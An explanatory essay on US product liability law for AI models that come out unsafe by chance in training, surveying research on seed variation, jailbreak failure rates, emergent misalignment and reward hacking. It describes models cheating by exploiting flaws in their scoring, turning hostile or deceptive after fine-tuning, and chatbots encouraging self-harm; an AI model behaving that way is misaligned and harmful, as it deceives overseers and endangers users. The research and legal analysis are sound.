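# Is an unlucky AI training run a manufacturing defect or a design defect?

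## How a model can come out unsafe by chance, and the law of defective products

Product liability law determines when the maker or seller of a product must pay for injuries it causes. American courts sort these claims by what was wrong with the product. A carmaker that leaves one bolt loose on one car faces a stricter rule than a carmaker that puts the fuel tank in a bad place on every car. AI models are hard to classify this way because chance affects how they turn out. A developer (the firm that trains the model) can carry out the same plan twice and get one model that behaves safely and another that does not. Every user receives a copy of whichever model the developer releases.

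### How developers train a model

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defines a model as a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. In a chatbot, the input is the conversation so far, and the output is a probability for each token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. The function contains a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. Training sets the weights; engineers don't write them by hand. The developer writes a recipe that fixes everything the developer can specify in advance: data, code, settings and training stages. A training run executes the recipe once from start to finish and produces one set of weights.

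A run begins with random weights, so the first predictions are gibberish. In pretraining, the long first stage, the training program feeds the model a batch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors, and moves on to the next batch. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained a family of small language models with 143,000 such updates, each on 1,024 passages of about 2,000 tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably refuse dangerous requests.

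Models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly in post-training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) followed a common sequence. They trained each base model first on example conversations, including some in which the assistant declines a harmful request, and then on pairs of answers with the better one labeled. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model's good answers. Developers now look to post-training for a growing share of their improvements, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's account of the International AI Safety Report.

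When the run ends, the developer saves the weights and puts exact copies on the computers that run the model for users. Everyone who uses the same version of the model therefore uses the same weights, including the customers of a deployer, a firm that offers the model as part of its own service. The weights normally don't change until the developer releases a new version.

### Where chance comes in

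Some of the chance in a training run is deliberate. A seed is a number that starts the computer's random choices, and the same seed always produces the same choices. Van der Wal and colleagues used the seed to set the initial weights and the make-up of each batch. Their software shuffled whole documents before cutting them into passages, so a new seed also changed which texts shared a passage. Order matters because each update starts from the weights left by the previous one. Post-training has its own seeds, which Chang and colleagues used to set the order of the examples. Reinforcement learning adds more chance because the model learns from answers that the software draws at random.

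The rest comes from the hardware. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine rounds every number to three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which the machine rounds back to 1,000, and a second 4 disappears in the same way. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which developers train models, compute many parts of a sum at once, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that the order in which the parts are combined varies with scheduling. Real chips keep far more digits, so the differences are tiny at first, but they can grow over thousands of updates. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model.

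A developer therefore cannot rely on reusing a seed to reproduce a model. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same initial weights and data order. They then compared which jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) worked on each model. The repeats resembled the original only slightly more than runs from other seeds did.

Sibling runs are runs of the same recipe that differ only by chance. Van der Wal and colleagues found that most siblings perform similarly on ordinary tests, with a few outliers. Siblings also take a lot of computing to train. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models of 7 billion weights each, a modest size today, and Chang and colleagues put the GPU time at about 15,000 hours per model. The developer of a much larger model may well have only one finished run and no siblings to compare it with.

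### Four problems behind a dangerous answer

A dangerous answer from a chatbot may come from any of four problems. Researchers could distinguish most of them by asking the same model the same question many times and by training another model with the same recipe.

| Problem | What happened | Asking the same model again | Training the recipe again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky run | The developer followed the recipe, and by chance the model came out markedly less safe than its siblings typically are | Bad answers stay more frequent than in siblings | The new model is probably safer |
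| Execution error | The developer made a mistake in carrying out the recipe, such as leaving out a dataset | Bad answers stay frequent | The new model is safer if the developer avoids the mistake |
| Shared flaw | The recipe leads every run to the same weakness | Bad answers stay frequent | The new model has the same weakness |
| Randomness of single answers | The model gave a rare bad answer among many good ones | The next answer is probably fine | The new model also gives a rare bad answer |

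The Brookings Institution's *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* gives an example of an execution error. A firm tells its customers that its software for reading MRI scans will learn from the conclusions of human radiologists, but by oversight never builds that feature. Because the product departed from the firm's plan, an injured patient can allege a manufacturing defect in the ordinary way. Other flaws are shared across training runs. The models that Chang and colleagues trained all tended to fail against the strongest jailbreaks, so another run of the same recipe would not have fixed the problem.

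The randomness in individual answers arises after training. Chatbots usually pick each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so the same weights can produce different answers to the same question. Answers can still vary when random sampling is switched off. *Stochastic CHAOS* explains that when two tokens have almost equal probability, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer may diverge after one different word. Chang and colleagues collected 20 answers to every prompt from every model and measured the share in which the model failed to refuse.

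In a lawsuit, the four problems would be hard to tell apart. A model from an unlucky run gives bad answers more often than its siblings do, but it may still give them rarely, so a transcript of one terrible conversation fits all four rows of the table. The developer's records may show that a dataset was missing, but they don't show that a run was unlucky. Proving that requires siblings to compare it with, or a good estimate of how siblings would behave.

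### The three kinds of defect

The simplest claim against a manufacturer is negligence, which means carelessness. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2024), one of the state's model jury instructions, defines a maker as negligent if it takes less care than a reasonably careful maker would in similar circumstances. Jurors weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm, as far as the maker knew or should have known of them, against the burden of preventing it. Testing bears on what the maker should have known, because skipping a reasonable test can leave it ignorant of a danger the test would have revealed. The plaintiff must also prove harm and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing it.

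Under strict liability the plaintiff need not prove carelessness. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces this rule to the spread of mass production in the mid-twentieth century, and to cases such as a Coca-Cola bottle exploding because of a hairline crack. Courts reasoned that the bottler was better placed than the customer to test bottles and to spread the cost of injuries through insurance or prices, and that the customer could hardly find out what had gone wrong inside the factory. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body whose Restatements summarise American law but don't bind courts, adopted the rule in section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts.

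The Institute's next summary, the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability of 1998, sorts defects into three categories. Section 2, which CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* prints in full, defines them as follows:

- **Manufacturing defect, 2(a).** A product has this defect when it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised" by those who prepared and marketed it.
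- **Design defect, 2(b).** The foreseeable dangers "could have been reduced or avoided by the adoption of a reasonable alternative design", and the lack of that alternative "renders the product not reasonably safe".
- **Inadequate instructions or warnings, 2(c).** Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable dangers, and without them the product is not reasonably safe.

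The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability* (2025) requires a plaintiff claiming a manufacturing defect to prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that the product had the defect when it left the defendant's possession, and that the defect was a substantial factor in causing harm. California defines a manufacturing defect more broadly than the Restatement does. Under the Judicial Council of California's *1202. Strict Liability* (2003), a product has one if it differs from the maker's design or specifications or from "other typical units of the same product line".

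Texas is stricter about proof. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), which CALI reprints, the rear axle assembly of a three-month-old pickup truck came apart. The owner said this caused his crash, while Ford said it resulted from the crash. The jury found a manufacturing defect. The Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jurors that a truck with a manufacturing defect must deviate "from its specifications or planned output". The court added that the plaintiff must identify the specific deviation, and that a product's failure does not normally prove one. Other courts sometimes apply the malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed. Ramakrishnan would extend this doctrine to negligence claims over AI.

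Design defects need a different test, because every unit has the same design and comparing units can't reveal the flaw. The Supreme Court of California set out two tests in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), in which a worker was hurt while operating a high-lift loader that had no outriggers, the extending arms that keep some such machines steady. Under the consumer expectations test, he could win by proving that the loader performed less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, which California calls risk-benefit, the jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits. It considers the gravity and likelihood of the danger, and the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer alternative. Once the worker showed that the design caused his injury, the court required the manufacturer to justify the design.

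Most of these points vary by state. In Texas, the plaintiff must prove a safer alternative design. The New Jersey Courts' model jury charge treats that state's "reasonable safer design" test as a limited form of risk-utility balancing. Nevada has long used the consumer expectations test, as its supreme court noted in a case about a Ford Excursion's roof, included in CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*. Sharkey writes that most courts apply some form of risk-utility test, but that few have fully adopted the Restatement's requirement of a reasonable alternative design.

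The consumer expectations test has limits even where courts accept it. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), the judge must first decide whether ordinary consumers can form minimum safety expectations about the product. A complicated product can qualify if it fails in a way that ordinary consumers would recognize as unsafe from common experience. A chatbot that urges a suicidal teenager on might qualify, but one that makes a subtle error in a medical summary probably would not.

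It is debatable how strict the liability for design defects really is. The Supreme Court of California insisted that jurors judge the product with hindsight and disregard the maker's conduct, so reasonable precautions are no defence. A California appeals court later wrote that in design cases "no practical difference exists between negligence and strict liability". The evidence for the two overlaps heavily because both depend on what a safer product would have cost. For claims about warnings, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) also requires the plaintiff to show that the risk was known, or knowable from generally accepted science, when the defendant made or sold the product.

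All three categories apply only to products, and courts have not settled whether a model is a product or a service. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly covers AI developers today.

### A bad bottle and a bad run

The standard example of a manufacturing defect is still an exploding soda bottle. The Supreme Court of California, recalling a case it had decided in 1944, wrote of "the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes without explanation". We can tell what the bottler meant to sell by looking at the other 9,999.

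Compare a hypothetical chatbot developer whose training recipe produces an unlucky run one time in ten. A model from an unlucky run encourages self-harm in 1 of every 10,000 crisis conversations, meaning conversations with users who are thinking of hurting themselves. A model from any other run does so in 1 of every 1,000,000. The service handles a million crisis conversations a month. If each answer encouraging self-harm counts as one harm, a model from an unlucky run causes about 100 harms a month and a model from any other run causes about one. The average over many runs would be about 11 harms a month (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9), but any model the developer released would cause either about 100 or about one.

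A bottler that sells a million bottles a month, one in ten thousand of them bad, also injures about 100 people a month. But the bottler has about 100 chance faults a month, each spoiling one bottle, whereas the developer had a single one, during training, that spoiled every copy of the model. Each person the bottler injured had a bottle that differed from the others on the shelf, while the chatbot's victims used the same weights as the 999,900 people who came to no harm that month.

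Every way of describing a manufacturing defect gives the same answer for the bottle, but not for the unlucky run. The model does not depart from the recipe, because the developer followed it. Nor does it differ from the other units on the market, and in that respect it resembles a bad design. It does differ from the models that other runs of the same recipe would produce, but the developer never sold those and may never have trained them. It also falls short of the safe behaviour that the developer wanted. However, Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns that if the developer's aim is the standard, every harm that a safety measure was supposed to prevent becomes a departure from the intended design.

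The choice of comparison determines what the family of one of the hundred must prove. If the run is a manufacturing defect, they must show that the model departed from its intended design and that this caused the harm, and the developer's care is irrelevant. If it is a design defect under section 2(b), they must identify a reasonable alternative design, even though the developer's existing recipe would have produced a safe model nine times out of ten.

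## Experiments that train the same model more than once

The direct way to find out how other runs of a recipe behave is to train it again. Chang and colleagues did this in October 2026 with models that had learned to refuse harmful requests. They took base models of 1 billion weights that an earlier project, DataDecide, had pretrained on 25 different collections of text, using three seeds for each collection. They gave every base model the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 models (25 × 3 × 2). The recipes share the same code, settings and safety training, and differ only in their pretraining text.

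Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its answers that did not refuse. The repeated answers help separate luck in training from luck in answering. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured luck in answering on finished models. They switched between refusing and complying at an average rate of 19.4 percent under ordinary random sampling and 7.8 percent with random sampling turned off.

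### Siblings fail on different prompts

Chang and colleagues compared models in pairs by correlating their failure rates across all the prompts. A correlation of 1 means that one model's failure rates rise and fall exactly in step with the other's. A correlation of 0 means that one model's failures give no help in predicting the other's. Because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, even two identical models would score below 1. To correct for this, the researchers measured each model's reliability, which is how well its rates agree between two halves of its own answers, adjusted to the full 20:

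corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of model A × reliability of model B)

For example, an observed correlation of 0.76 between two models with reliabilities of 0.95 becomes 0.80.

| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| One recipe and one pretraining seed, but separate pretraining runs | 0.844 |
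| One recipe, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the recipe nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Averaged over all 25 recipes, pretraining again on the same text lowered the correlation from 0.984 to 0.811, and changing the text as well lowered it to 0.779. The order was the same within each recipe. On one recipe, the gap between sharing and not sharing a pretraining run also appeared in models of 150 million and 300 million weights, and it persisted with different safety data. Two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers by hand, without knowing which model had written them, and found the gap there too.

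A run's failures are distinctive enough to identify it. Given one model's failure rates, Chang and colleagues could always pick out the other model from the same pretraining run among all 75 runs. With only 50 random prompts, they still succeeded 98 percent of the time. The pattern of weaknesses is therefore a lasting property of the weights.

Even so, a correlation of 0.811 is high, and siblings share most of their weaknesses, including many of the worst. On the 10 percent of prompts that one model failed most often, a sibling from another pretraining run failed only about 7 percent less often. Of the prompts that one model failed at least nine times in ten, such a sibling also failed 60.9 percent at least nine times in ten, compared with 75.0 percent for a model from the same pretraining run.

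### How often a model fails

A court would probably care less about which prompts defeat a model than about how often the model fails. Here the recipe matters much more. Chang and colleagues took each model's average failure rate and split the variance among the 150 models, a standard measure of spread, into three parts:

| Source of the differences | Share of the variance | 95 percent interval |
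|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

Chance thus accounts for about half of the variance, though the intervals are wide. The shares also depend on how much the recipes differ. All 25 recipes had the same safety training, and if some had lacked it, the recipe's share would surely have been much larger.

Half of the variance can still be a small amount. A single model's failure rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 percentage points, while the overall failure rate was 53 percent according to the judge model. If runs follow a bell curve, about one in forty would be nearly 7 points worse than its recipe's average, failing in 60 percent of answers instead of 53. That difference is far smaller than in the hypothetical case described earlier, where the unlucky run was a hundred times as dangerous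 as other models from the same recipe, although an average over thousands of prompts can hide a big difference on a few of them. The judge model also missed many refusals, and an audit against human labels lowered the overall failure rate to 28 percent.

Differences of a few points can mislead a developer choosing between recipes. Chang and colleagues ranked pairs of recipes by testing one model from each, and 23.4 percent of the time the order was the opposite of the one they got from all six models per recipe. Testing three pretraining runs per recipe instead of one would cut the typical error from 3.44 points to 1.99.

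### The same seed gives a different model

The second row of the correlation table comes from the two same-seed repeats in the previous section. Across the original run and its repeats, models correlated at 0.844 on average, with a 95 percent interval of 0.835 to 0.853. For the same recipe, models from different seeds correlated at 0.814, and models from one pretraining run correlated at 0.985.

Different computers don't explain the result, because the two repeats ran on the same kind of hardware and software and still correlated at only 0.851. In other runs the researchers reused only the initial weights or only the data order, and detected no increase in the correlation in either case. Models from one pretraining run share the whole course of that run.

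Runs with the same seed diverged, which complicates any argument that the seed is part of the design. However, the evidence comes from one seed and one training recipe, and the interval accounts for variation in the choice of prompts but not in the choice of base model.

### Luck in fine-tuning

Chance also affects fine-tuning, in which a firm trains a finished model a little further on its own examples. Deployers often do this to adapt a model to their business. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on two popular sets of harmless questions and answers. For each combination of model and dataset, they made five copies that differed only in the seed, and they gave every copy 440 unsafe requests. A copy's harmfulness score is the share of those requests it fulfilled.

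In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion weights could score 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of that difference is probably due to randomness in the model's answers. For each combination, fine-tuning also made the model much more harmful than it had been, although the training examples were harmless. Most of the harm here came from the training recipe, and the seed affected how severe it was. A deployer whose copy scored 0.73 would still have a much more harmful model than the original.

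Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit makes a model hostile or deceptive on unrelated subjects. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on computer code with security holes, and separately fine-tuned the same models on secure code for comparison. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences about topics such as power, violence and deception, and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 as fully aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly lower than the version trained on secure code.

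Only two of the 12 models were misaligned with both seeds. Three more were misaligned with one seed and not the other.

| Model | Drop in score, first seed | Drop in score, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

\* Statistically significant

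Six of the other models showed no such effect with either seed, and the last showed none with its only seed. The difference between seeds in the three split results may be smaller than it appears, because all three models scored lower with both seeds, and Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed the 0.05 threshold for significance with its first seed (p = 0.051). With at most two seeds per model, Schreiber and Goldstein could show that the effect varies but not how often it occurs.

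The seed also affected when misalignment began. Schreiber and Goldstein saved versions of each model during its roughly 40 training steps and looked for the last safe one. For Qwen3-235B, that was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer that tested only the first run and then always stopped at step 24 would have got a misaligned model from the second. Checking each run's saved versions works better. In five of the seven cases of misalignment, stopping at the last safe version avoided the problem and kept at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the coding task.

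### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on the developer's ordinary test. That test uses examples of the same kind as the training data, so its results don't distinguish the models. Which one the developer gets depends on chance, and the models may behave differently in real use. The paper contrasts underspecification with a conflict built into the training data, which would give every identically trained model the same defect.

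In one experiment, researchers trained ten models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting point of the final training stage. The models performed similarly on the standard test, but their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early Google language model, five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 models agreed with human raters almost equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. They differed much more in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between those associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Accuracy was only weakly related to stereotyping, so picking the most accurate model would not have been a good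 way to avoid a biased one.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues released 25 models with *The MultiBERTs* (2021), each from a full repeat of BERT's pretraining, so that other researchers could separate findings about an artifact (one trained model) from findings about the procedure that produced it. Product law makes a similar distinction between a product and its design.

Van der Wal and colleagues got more reassuring results from 50 runs, ten at each of five model sizes. Only two runs stood out on ordinary tests, both at the largest size of 410 million weights. Models of the same size with similar scores still gave different answers to many individual questions. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores on gender bias tests also varied widely, which van der Wal and colleagues attributed more to unreliable tests than to real differences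 between the models. The same doubt applies to any experiment that measures a subtle trait with a short test.

### Abilities that only some runs acquire

So far the differences have mostly been of degree, but models that differ only in their random seed can also fall into two separate groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add long numbers, using hundreds of seeds. At many model sizes, some models could add numbers longer than any in their training and others mostly failed. Few fell in between, so an average over the runs would describe almost none of them.

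Repeating full pretraining for large language models was too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues instead replaced the last layers of a finished model with random weights and trained it further, 80 times for each mixture of data. When 10 percent of the data consisted of multiple-choice questions, models with 500 million weights split into two groups: those that scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, and those that scored at least as well as guessing. When the share rose above 20 percent, all 80 models learned the format. A model three times as large learned it reliably even at 10 percent. The developer's choices about data and model size therefore changed the odds of failure, although the outcome of any one run was a matter of luck.

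In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied why language models gain abilities so suddenly. These models use components called attention heads to determine which earlier words to draw on when predicting the next one. To continue a repeated sequence, for instance, some heads must find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed it. The researchers tested this copying ability in models trained from ten seeds at each of several sizes. In the smaller models it appeared at unpredictable points in training, and with some seeds it never appeared. All ten models with 160 million weights learned it, as did all ten with 410 million. When they copied the attention patterns from a version saved just after the ability appeared into one saved just before, the earlier version gained most of the ability at once.

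Social behaviour can also differ between seeds. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes language models trained by reinforcement learning to play games in which players can cooperate or betray each other. In one game, two seeds ended at the reward that constant betrayal earns, while the others did better. In the failed runs, a technical fault also made the models drift from the required answer format, so their low reward may reflect a training breakdown more than a selfish strategy.

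These experiments suggest that larger models acquire a given ability more reliably, though a large model could still be unreliable at skills it is only just able to learn. They don't show whether the ability to refuse a dangerous request also depends on the seed.

### Where the evidence runs out

Few researchers repeat full pretraining runs, and those who do use models that are small by commercial standards. Even experiments that need much less compute often use a single seed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tunes eight open models on thirteen datasets to compare how misaligned they become, but runs each combination only once. Its margins of error therefore leave out most of the variation between runs.

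These measurements are also only indirect evidence about injuries. Jailbreak prompts come from people trying to get around the safeguards, whereas the plaintiff in a lawsuit may be a third party or a user who asked for help in good faith. A failure to refuse may produce a useless answer that harms nobody. None of these experiments measured how often siblings give the kind of disastrous reply that might occur once in ten thousand ordinary conversations. A difference of a few points in refusals could therefore accompany a much larger or smaller difference in injuries.

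### How much a recipe leaves to chance

No single figure describes how much runs of the same recipe differ, because one behaviour can stay nearly the same across runs while another varies widely. The overall scores of larger models tend to be steady. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three reinforcement-learning runs of a 35-billion-weight model succeeded on 48.0, 46.8 and 48.8 percent of tasks. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the coding scores of a 32-billion-weight model had a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of less than half a point across three seeds, compared with 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-weight model.

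A total can stay steady across runs while its parts vary. In one of the 32-billion-weight setups, the share of failures due to wrong answers had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a 35-billion-weight model that learned to reason in Greek. With all three seeds, the model always reasoned in Greek, as intended, but the share of cases in which it never produced the requested answer line ranged from 3 to 41 percent. Changing the seed affected the results more than any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tried. However, three runs are too few to estimate the variation precisely. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, but the true one could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7.

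All these large-model experiments start from one shared model and repeat only the later stages of training. They therefore don't measure the effect of chance in pretraining, which was the larger of the two sources of chance variation in how often Chang and colleagues' models failed.

*ufakzeka-1* (2026), an account of building a Turkish model with only 151 million weights, shows how a developer can reduce variation between seeds. With three seeds, the released recipe gave 3, 9 and 18 failures on a 50-question check. On another check, the model at first refused only 34 of the 64 requests it should have. After the developers added the missing class of examples to the training data, it refused all 64, and still did when the seed changed. That check reused a template from the safety data, which made it easier to pass. Still, the contrast suggests that thorough training data can stop a behaviour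 from depending on the seed.

### What a developer can know in advance

Researchers have published evidence for years that sibling models vary, so any developer can know it. Estimating the size of the variation before an expensive run is harder, but in *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did so for one kind of bad behaviour, reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in reinforcement learning by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They built such flaws into a set of programming problems and recorded 325 training runs. For each run they noted the onset, the first step at which the model cheated in at least half of its sampled answers.

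In repeated runs of one recipe, cheating became common at different times. Training can only reward a cheat that the model has already tried, so when cheating is rare at first, the timing depends heavily on when the model happens to try it. Deng and colleagues wrote a simulator that tracks how likely the model is to cheat on each problem and how a reward for one answer changes the others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 600-million-weight model, used it to predict the range of onset times for eight new recipes with a 4-billion-weight model, and compared the predictions with real runs.

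The simulator's predictions of a recipe's median onset of cheating were off by 11.3 percent on average, compared with 23.5 percent for estimates from five real runs of the same recipe. The researchers also used the simulator to choose four new, safer orderings of the training problems. In real runs, cheating began 96.6 percent later on average with these than with four baseline orderings. But the researchers knew what the cheating would look like and could detect it automatically. A developer may not know which dangerous behaviour to simulate.

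Another method needs only one run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-weight models with ten different sets of initial weights and ten different data orders. The tests whose scores varied most between these models were largely the ones whose scores also varied most between the last saved versions of a single run. The fit was 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order, where 1 is perfect. A developer could use this to see which of its test results depend heavily on luck. However, the tests covered knowledge, mathematics and coding, not safety. And if runs fall into separate good and bad groups, even a bad run's scores might be steady at the end.

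For refusals, the most direct method is to train several small models on the same recipe with different seeds. On one recipe, Chang and colleagues found that the correlation between models from different pretraining seeds was 0.784 at 150 million weights, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at 1 billion. The smallest models would therefore have given a fair idea of how much the largest ones differed. It is still unknown whether this holds for the far larger models the public uses.

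Even with a good estimate of the variation, a developer can't tell whether its own run was unlucky. Some bad runs can be detected during training. The training error jumped suddenly in the two outliers that van der Wal and colleagues found. But the ordinary test doesn't reveal the problem in an underspecified model, so the developer has to test the finished model for the particular danger.

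## Three ways to fit a bad training run into American defect law

Suppose the hypothetical developer described earlier released the model from its unlucky run, and a court accepts that a chatbot is a product. The family of a user who died after the chatbot encouraged self-harm could make three claims.

| Claim | What the family must prove about the model | Does the developer's care matter? |
|---|---|---|
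| Manufacturing defect | It departed from its intended design | No |
| Design defect | In most states, that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger | In practice, yes |
| Malfunction | It failed in a way that ordinarily results from a defect, whichever kind that was | Not in product law, but it would in a version proposed for negligence |

Whichever claim they choose, they must also connect the flaw to the death.

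Legal scholars disagree about which claim suits AI, and some are working on guidance for judges. In October 2024, the American Law Institute's council approved *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to draw principles for AI cases from existing tort law. Geistfeld is a reporter for the project, and the participants include Ramakrishnan, Sharkey and Bryan Choi, a law professor who would judge developers more than their products.

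### Mistakes in carrying out the recipe

Execution errors are the easiest to call manufacturing defects. Suppose the developer's recipe includes a set of example conversations in which the assistant refuses to encourage self-harm and directs the user to a crisis line. An engineer mistypes a file name, and the training program skips the set. The family can compare the recipe with the training log and point to the missing file. That should satisfy even the Supreme Court of Texas, which requires plaintiffs to identify a specific deviation. Manufacturing defects often involve human errors in production, as Sharkey (2024) notes in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*.

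Every copy of the model would share this flaw, which is unusual for a manufacturing defect. Ramakrishnan writes that lawyers generally understand manufacturing defects as flaws in how a maker built a particular item, and that dangerous chatbot behaviour therefore probably doesn't qualify. But section 2(a) of the Restatement (Third) compares a product with its intended design and doesn't mention other units, so the number of bad copies can't settle the question by itself. If a factory used the wrong steel in a whole year's output of ladders, every ladder would depart from its design.

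Mistakes can also happen after training. Suppose the developer copies the weights to thousands of servers, and a technician gives one group of servers a wrong setting that makes them pick improbable words. Users whose conversations go to those servers get a worse chatbot than everyone else. This case closely resembles the exploding bottle, because most units are sound and a few are not. It also meets California's test, because the product differs from typical units of the same line. The family would need the developer's records to show which server handled the conversation.

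Causation can be hard to prove even when the mistake is obvious. To show that the skipped examples mattered, an expert might train a new model with the same recipe and include the examples. But the new model would differ from the old one partly by chance. Given the spread that Chang and colleagues measured, an improvement of two or three percentage points after one retraining would prove little. The expert would need several runs with the examples and several without, and few families could pay for that.

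### What did the developer intend?

An unlucky run involves no mistake, so the family needs to show that the model departed from some other standard. That standard could be the developer's written instructions, its public statements about how the model should behave, or the models that the training recipe typically produces. The table below applies these three standards to five explanations for an answer that encouraged self-harm.

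| Explanation | Departs from the written instructions? | Departs from the stated behaviour? | Departs from typical sibling runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped dataset | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong server setting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unlucky run | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weakness shared by every run | No | Yes | No |
| Rare bad answer from a typical model | No | Yes | No |

The written instructions are the easiest standard to apply, because the developer has records of what it planned and what it did. Under this standard, an unlucky run is never a manufacturing defect, which is hard to reconcile with the bottle cases. A bottler is liable for a cracked bottle however carefully it followed its procedures, because courts compare the bottle with a sound one. By the same logic, a developer that followed its recipe may still have failed to produce the model it meant to make.

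However, a developer can't specify the right weights in advance the way a bottler can specify a sound bottle, down to the thickness of the glass. The developer can only describe the behaviour it wants, for example that the chatbot never encourages self-harm.

In the July 2026 article, Geistfeld objects to using such statements as the standard. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate when sensors register certain physical triggers. If it inflates as specified and a passenger is still injured, it has worked as intended. AI developers, by contrast, typically state their safety goals as outcomes, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Every crash or harmful answer then departs from the intended design, no matter how careful the developer was or how unavoidable the failure. This is why the middle column of the table contains only "yes".

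Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax" on safety measures. Two hypothetical developers have chatbots that would each give 100 harmful answers a month. One adds a filter, states that its purpose is to block harmful answers, and stops 99 of them. That developer is strictly liable for the one that gets through. The other adds no filter and states no goal that its 100 harmful answers could depart from. It avoids strict liability, though it might still lose a design-defect case.

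The objection is strongest against goals that allow no failures. Factory specifications usually include tolerances, and a developer could likewise state that its chatbot will encourage self-harm in no more than, say, one crisis conversation in a million. In the hypothetical case, a typical model would meet that limit and the unlucky one would exceed it a hundredfold. A court could then find a manufacturing defect without treating every harm as one. But developers write their own statements, and a developer that feared lawsuits would set a loose limit or none at all.

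### Expectations and warnings

Geistfeld proposes returning to section 402A, the 1965 rule on strict liability. According to the usual history, which Pushaw attributes to Professor Priest, its founders wanted only to make it easier to recover for manufacturing defects and didn't foresee that courts would extend it to designs and warnings. Geistfeld uses Michael Green's research to argue that the section rests on an implied warranty that the product won't malfunction in ways that frustrate consumers' expectations. Because this warranty belongs to tort law, the victim need not have bought the product from the maker, and a disclaimer in a contract doesn't cancel it.

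On this view, a safety measure malfunctions only if it performs more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers who have been adequately warned about a product's inherent dangers don't expect it to be free of risk, so one harmful answer doesn't prove a malfunction. Developers therefore aren't liable merely because a safety measure is imperfect.

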